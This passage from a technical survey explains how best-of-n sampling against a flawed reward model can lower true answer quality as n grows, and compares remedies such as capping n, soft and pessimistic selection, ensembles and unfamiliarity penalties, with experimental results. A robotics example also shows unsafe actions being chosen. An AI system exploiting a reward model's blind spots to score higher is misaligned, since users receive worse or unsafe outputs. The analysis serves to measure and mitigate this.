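| Partly | 100 | −0.1% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| In proportion | 10 | 10.3% | 14.0% | 28.2% |
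| In proportion | 100 | 9.9% | 28.2% | 39.6% |

If delay doesn't depend on batch size, there is little reason to split a large batch. The large saving in the last row occurs only when the server is so full that it processes the answers one at a time. Jacobson and colleagues expect typical servers to fall between these two extremes, where the method saved under 3 percent. Better estimates of $u$ would help more on those servers than measuring the delay does.

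Even these figures rest on favourable assumptions. The simulated delays varied widely, with a standard deviation twice the mean, and the first batch's delay perfectly predicted the second's after adjusting for batch size. The simulation also assumed that delay was unrelated to score, but longer answers take more time to write and may score higher. An operator with a stored pool could rerun the simulation using logged real delays before changing a live system.

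## When more samples make answers worse, 2023 to 2026

True quality can fall while the reward model's score keeps rising. The stopping rules in the previous section don't account for this, because they treat a higher score as a better answer and stop sampling only to save compute. Gao and colleagues measured the fall in 2022 but could not derive the shape of their curve. Researchers have since worked out which errors in a reward model cause it and have proposed several ways to prevent it, though it is less clear how often anyone needs them.

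### The top of the score range

As n grows, best-of-n picks from a thinner slice at the top of the score range. The returned answer scores above the 99th percentile of the generator's answers unless all n samples fall below it, so the probability is $1 - 0.99^n$, or 15 percent at n = 16 and 47 percent at n = 64. A benchmark that averages over all pairs of answers hardly tests this slice.

Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of answers with CDF value $u$. The CDF value of the best of n answers has density $nu^{n-1}$, as derived earlier, so the expected quality of the returned answer is

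$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) base their analysis in *Whether or Where?* on this identity, which they credit to earlier work including *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025).

In an invented example, 40 percent of the answers scored below the median are right. Between the median and the 99th percentile, 70 percent are right. In the top 1 percent, where the reward model has a blind spot, only 30 percent are right.

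| n | Returned answers from the top 1 percent | Returned answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 55% |
| 6 | 6% | 67% |
| 16 | 15% | 64% |
| 64 | 47% | 51% |
| 256 | 92% | 33% |

A flaw in one answer out of a hundred makes best-of-64 worse than no selection at all.

To see when quality can fall, consider what one more sample does. It matters only if it beats the current best. For any level $u$, the chance that the best of n lies below $u$ and the newcomer above it is $u^n(1-u)$. Adding up the changes in $Q$ that the newcomer jumps over gives

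$$V(n+1) - V(n) = \int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

The weight $u^n(1-u)$ is never negative, so quality can fall with n only if $Q$ decreases somewhere. The weight peaks at $u = n/(n+1)$, which at n = 64 is about the 98.5th percentile. A flaw at much higher percentiles has almost no effect until n is larger. For example, a flaw that affects only the top 0.01 percent of answers can change the result at n = 32 by at most 0.3 percent of the quality range. Gui and colleagues conclude that even if quality rises up to the largest n tested, it could still fall at larger n.

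### Which errors are dangerous

Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent random error, and quality has a maximum. Gao and colleagues found that normally distributed errors can't reverse the gains from sampling. Gui and colleagues extended the analysis to other error distributions and found that whether errors can reverse the gains depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

Take answers that are either good (quality 1) or bad (quality 0), half of each. A good answer needs an error of 9 to reach a score of 10, and a bad one needs an error of 10. The chance that a high-scoring answer is good depends on how much rarer the second error is:

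| Distribution of errors | Score 3 | Score 10 | Score 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Cauchy (heavy tails), scale 1 | 67% | 55% | 52% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so a high score is strong evidence of quality. With exponential tails, each extra point makes an error 2.7 times rarer, however large the error already is. Beyond some point, a higher score is no stronger evidence of quality, and quality levels off above the average. With heavy tails, an error of 10 is almost as common as an error of 9. An extreme score is then very weak evidence, and quality gradually returns to that of an unselected answer.

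Selection can do worse than that if errors are larger on bad answers. If the errors in the example stay normal but their standard deviation doubles for bad answers, an answer that scores 2 is good 67 percent of the time, one that scores 3 is good 45 percent of the time, and one that scores 5 is good less than 2 percent of the time. Most of the extreme scores now belong to bad answers because the reward model's errors on them vary more. This seems a realistic worry, since there are more ways for an answer to be bad than to be good, and the reward model's training will have covered fewer of them.

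Simulations with n up to 512 matched these predictions. With the heaviest tails tested, making the reward model more accurate, by raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95, moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and cut the loss after it by 40 percent, but quality still fell. Quality also fell in one simulation where the reward model ranked answers well on average, with an accuracy of 0.83, but made larger errors on bad answers.

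### Sixty-five real pairings

Gui and colleagues examined how often real reward models have such a flaw, using the public answer pools from the PPE benchmark, with 32 answers per prompt from four generators. They tested thirteen reward models on five tasks (mathematics, science, general knowledge, Python programming and following instructions), giving 65 pairings of model and task. For each pairing, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers with the share among all 32.

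The top four were worse than average in six pairings, all of them in programming:

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best n | Accuracy lost from the best n to n = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | 1 | 16.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | 2 | 5.9 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | 2 | 4.3 |

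Where the best n is 1, selecting among even two samples made answers worse. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall as n increased. The Nemotron model has 340 billion parameters, so large size did not prevent answers from getting worse.

The second column helps explain these failures. Four of the six reward models ranked programs less accurately than chance, and the other two barely beat it. These models could not judge code at all levels of the ranking, not just at the top, and an ordinary accuracy test would reveal this. The wrong programs that scored highly tended to be longer and better documented than other wrong programs, and they were more likely to parse without errors. They also contained fewer examples or checks.

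Results also depend on which model generates the samples. Eurus's four top-ranked programs were correct 13 percentage points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did.

### Capping n

The remedy that takes the least compute is to sample fewer answers. Gui and colleagues split each task's prompts in half. If the top four answers were worse than average on one half, they chose the number of samples, n, that worked best on that half and tested it as a cap on the other. Across the six bad pairings, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with n = 32, and the gain remained statistically significant for four of them.

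They also asked what predicts whether a cap will help. They measured each predictor by the chance that it ranks a case where the cap clearly helped above one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The comparison of the top four answers scored 0.983 and ordinary ranking accuracy 0.972, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cap clearly helped in only nine of the 130 half-tasks, so neither figure is precise. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, scored 0.355, worse than guessing, so the shape of the score distribution evidently can't replace checking whether the high-scoring answers are right.

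HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, also finds a cap from labelled answers. It converts scores to CDF values and looks for the n at which the derivative of $V(n)$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\log u)\, u^{n-1}\, du = 0$$

For plain best-of-n, HedgeTune adds little to the WebGPT formula, which gives the whole curve from the same labels. It is more useful for setting the strength of the softer selection rules described below.

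It rests on a theorem that is too strong: that for any bounded measure of true quality, quality either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. For example, suppose the lowest-scoring 30 percent of answers are wrong, the next 60 percent right, the next 9.9 percent wrong and the top 0.1 percent right. The returned answer is then right 72 percent of the time at n = 2, 5 percent at n = 40 and 63 percent at n = 1,000. $V$ does, however, have no more turning points than $Q$, as Gui and colleagues prove. Plotting the curve is safer than trusting a single solution of the equation.

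### Choosing less sharply

Instead of sampling less, a program can avoid betting everything on the highest score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) draws one of the n answers at random, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{\beta r_j}}$$

Take four answers with scores of 3, 2.5, 1 and 0. At β = 1 the exponentials are 20.1, 12.2, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 36, so the first answer has a chance of 20.1/36, or 56 percent. The last column belongs to a rule described below:

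| Score | Best-of-n | Soft, β = 0.25 | Soft, β = 1 | Soft, β = 4 | Pessimistic, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 100% | 34% | 56% | 88% | 54% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 30% | 34% | 12% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 20% | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| 0.0 | 0% | 16% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

If the first answer's score is due to an error and only the second answer is right, soft selection at β = 1 returns the right answer a third of the time, while best-of-n never does. If only the first answer is right, soft selection returns a wrong answer 44 percent of the time.

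With β fixed, more samples bring the distribution of chosen answers closer to the tilted distribution $p^*$ from the section on token-level steering, and the remaining KL divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Extra samples therefore eventually stop raising the chosen answer's score on average. But this limits the damage only if $p^*$ is a good target, and $p^*$ still weights answers exponentially by score.

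In one test, Khalaf and colleagues built a flaw into the scores of 60,000 answers to one prompt, so that higher scores went with lower quality in the top 5 percent. From n = 50 onwards, soft selection with the best β gave about 10 percent higher quality than best-of-n, but finding that β required true-quality labels.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace the exponential with a straight line. Each answer gets the weight

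$$w_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r_i - c}{b}\right)$$

where $b$ sets how cautious the rule is and the program chooses $c$ so that the weights average 1. In the example, with b = 1, $c$ is 0.83 and the weights are 2.17, 1.67, 0.17 and 0. The program then goes through the answers, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts.

The difference from soft selection is clearest at the extremes. With scores between 0 and 1 and b = 0.1, no answer becomes more than about ten times as likely as under the generator. An exponential rule with β = 10 can favour one answer over another by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A mistakenly high score can therefore raise a rare answer's probability far more under the exponential rule.

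The guarantee depends on ε, the root mean squared error of the scores on the generator's own answers, and on the coverage $C$, which measures how far the generator is from the ideal selection. If a fifth of the answers are right and the ideal rule returns only right ones, each right answer becomes five times as likely and $C$ is 5. In general, $C$ is the average of this factor over the answers that the ideal rule returns. If the generator almost never writes a good answer, $C$ is huge and no selection rule can have a strong guarantee.

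With quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the ideal by at most about

$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The first term shrinks as sampling produces better answers, and the second grows as selection finds more of the reward model's mistakes. For C = 5 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.53 at n = 10, 0.15 at n = 100 and 0.32 at n = 1,000. Pessimistic selection with the right $b$ falls short by at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, or 0.02. This bound also holds for every larger n, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

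However, the right $b$ is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, and nobody knows either quantity for a new prompt. The method also needs more than $1/b$ samples (over two thousand in this example, if the logarithm is included) and an upper bound on the scores, which Bradley-Terry training does not provide. Gui and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because their data lacked the generator's likelihoods, but the published algorithm uses only the scores, their upper bound and $b$.

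In the main experiment, which used the small generator Phi-3-Mini and n = 8,192, pessimistic selection helped most clearly with the weakest reward model, OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter model. On school mathematics, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent relative to the generator alone, while pessimistic selection raised it by 0.9 percent. With the strongest reward model, ArmoRM, best-of-n gained 13.1 percent and pessimistic selection 12.4 percent. Most of the differences across three tasks were not statistically significant, even though Huang and colleagues picked the best $b$ in each case.

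They have a plausible explanation. When answers are simply right or wrong, the ideal rule raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n has nearly the same guarantee. The advantage over best-of-n should be larger for finer measures of quality, such as whether each step of a proof is correct, but they haven't tested this.

### Adjusting to each prompt

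Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, move between the exponential and the straight line from prompt to prompt. They rescale scores to between 0 and 1 and sort them from the highest, $r_{(1)}$, downwards. From the top K they compute

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{1 - r_{(K+1)}}{1 - r_{(i)}}, \qquad \alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa + \kappa_0}$$

and give each answer the weight $[1 + (\alpha-1)\beta r]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. This is a straight line at α = 2 and approaches $e^{\beta r}$ as α nears 1.

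With K = 2 and κ₀ = 0.1, top scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 give α = 1.91, so the rule is almost linear. Scores of 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60 give α = 1.28, so the choice is sharper. The idea is that scores are more likely to mislead when they come close to the ceiling. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, referring to the scores, whereas Gui and colleagues use the term for the errors.

In tests with n up to 1,024 on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and open-ended requests, Best-of-Tails reached higher true quality than pessimistic selection and avoided the decline in quality that best-of-n shows at large n. Its estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples. A more basic concern is that the method uses only scores. When many answers score near the maximum, they may be excellent or may share an error. Score spread was a poor predictor in the 65 pairings, which suggests that scores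 alone can't distinguish the two cases.

### Asking several reward models

Using several reward models helps if they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the last layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

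Suppose one answer gets 2.0 from all five reward models, and another gets 1, 1, 1, 1 and 7. Averaging the scores ranks the second answer higher (2.2 against 2.0), because one high score outweighs four low ones. Using the lowest score ranks the first answer higher (2.0 against 1), and so does subtracting half the variance from the average (2.0 against −0.7).

They repeated the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality and n up to 12,500. At the largest n, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models reached about 30 percent higher quality than single models did on average. The gain was about 75 percent when a quarter of the training labels were wrong, which is closer to how often people disagree. Quality did not decline at any n with the two cautious rules, but it did with the plain average when the labels were noisy.

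This remedy has two limits. First, the cautious rules compare scores between reward models, so the free offset for each prompt matters again. If one model happens to score all answers to a prompt 3 points higher than the rest, it will rarely give the lowest score and so will have little influence. Subtracting a reference score first would prevent that. Second, five models built from the same base and trained on the same dataset will make many of the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking.

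*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) objects to the memory and computation that ensembles add. How much they add depends on the size of the models. Five reward models with 0.6 billion parameters each need less computation than one with 8 billion.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If reward models fail mostly on answers unlike those they learned from, a program can lower the scores of such answers. Jinnai and colleagues (2024) do this by favouring answers close to the other samples. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this method measures closeness between numerical representations of the texts, and that the work grows with the square of n, the number of samples. They consider this impractical even at moderate n. Comparing all 2,016 pairs at n = 64 takes negligible computation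 if each comparison is simple arithmetic on stored vectors, but a lot if a neural network has to read both texts.

Yu and colleagues instead train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal vectors for ordinary answers from the generator. The network's error is low on text like its training data and high on unusual text, so the error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Their method, called caution, subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest result. Training the network requires prompts but no quality labels.

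These are the percentages of correct answers at n = 512, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and OpenAssistant's reward model:

| Task | Reward model alone | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The detector was trained only on GSM8K, so the lower two rows test it on unfamiliar tasks. In both, the best results came from ignoring the reward model completely. This reflects well on the detector, but it mostly shows how poor this reward model was on those tasks. Many BIG-Bench Hard questions offer only a few options, so an accuracy of 1.7 percent suggests that selection favoured wrongly formatted answers as well as wrong ones. In the paper's example, the answer that the reward model scored highest lacks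 the required final line, and the detector penalises it, probably for that reason.

### What each remedy requires and risks

| Remedy | What the user must supply | Extra computation | What it loses when the reward model is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on n, HedgeTune | Quality labels for a pool of answers | None | Nothing, unless chance in the labels sets the cap too low |
| Soft best-of-n | β, ideally tuned on labels | Almost none | The best answer, some of the time |
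| Pessimistic selection | A score ceiling and b, ideally tuned on labels | Almost none | Further gains at large n |
| Best-of-Tails | A score ceiling, β and κ₀, and at least 50 answers | Almost none | The best answer, some of the time |
| Ensemble of five | Five reward models on a common scale | Four more scorings per answer | Good answers that one member underrates |
| Staying near typical answers | A measure of similarity | Comparisons between all pairs | Rare, unusually good answers |
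| Caution | A detector trained on the generator's answers | About as much again as the scoring | Good answers in an unfamiliar style |

Few of these methods have been compared directly. In one comparison, Gui and colleagues tested a rank-based version of soft selection against their cap. Both gained 9.2 points on the six bad pairings. Across all 65 pairings, soft selection gained 0.7 points and the cap gained 0.9. Both methods had used labels from the other half of the prompts.

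### How often does quality fall?

The theorem by Khalaf and colleagues allows four outcomes, including steady improvement, despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". The theory describes what happens under given reward-model errors as the number of samples, n, grows without limit. It does not show which errors real reward models make, or whether any decline starts at n = 10 or n = 10 million.

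Measurements on real answers are mostly reassuring. Besides the 65 pairings, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school problems, and scored them with four reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. No accuracy curve showed a statistically clear fall up to n = 256, except when they gave a reward model the answers without the questions. Accuracy then peaked at n = 4 and lost 6 points by n = 256. The clear fall disappeared when they replaced the question with a placeholder, which kept the usual chat format, so the unusual format was probably part of the cause.

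Yu and colleagues found the opposite on the same school problems. With every reward model they tried, including two small ones from the same Skywork series, answers improved and then got worse as n grew. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Gui and colleagues' curves on those problems also peaked early, between n = 12 and n = 24, though the later losses were 0.3 to 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Yu and colleagues used a weaker generator and went up to n = 512, and both differences put more wrong answers among the samples to choose from.

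In other papers, the clearest drops in answer quality come from small reward models (44 million parameters for Coste and colleagues), older ones such as OpenAssistant's, or flaws that the researchers added deliberately. With a good recent reward model and a task similar to its training data, quality may drop little or not at all at n = 32. There is more reason to suspect a drop with code, unusual formats or weak generators.

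The same pattern appears in robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot's control model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time. A second simulator with deliberate errors predicted the outcome of each, and the robot carried out the one that scored best for progress and safety. Across 60 tasks, increasing the number of proposals from 1 to 75 still raised safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 percent, compared with 49.8 percent with perfect predictions. But in a task the researchers singled out, handing over a soda, completion fell from 50 percent with 5 proposals to 10 percent with 75, over ten attempts each. Soft selection recovered 1 to 4 points on average, depending on the type of error.

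Considering 75 proposals instead of 5 also increased the number of decisions in which the robot would choose an unsafe movement that the simulator had predicted to be safe. The count rose from 95 to 161, even under a rule that rejected every movement with a predicted violation. No rule that relies on the same predictions can catch these cases, so the only protection is an independent check on the chosen action.

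For text, the corresponding check is to label some of the answers that the reward model scores highest. Someone who plans to use n = 32 can generate 32 answers to each of a few hundred prompts and compare the top four with four random ones. If the top four are no better, more sampling is wasteful or harmful. If they are better, the result supports using n = 32 with that generator on that kind of prompt. It is not evidence about n = 1,000, where 63 percent of the returned answers would come from the top 0.1 percent of scores, because a pool of 32 rarely includes answers from that range.
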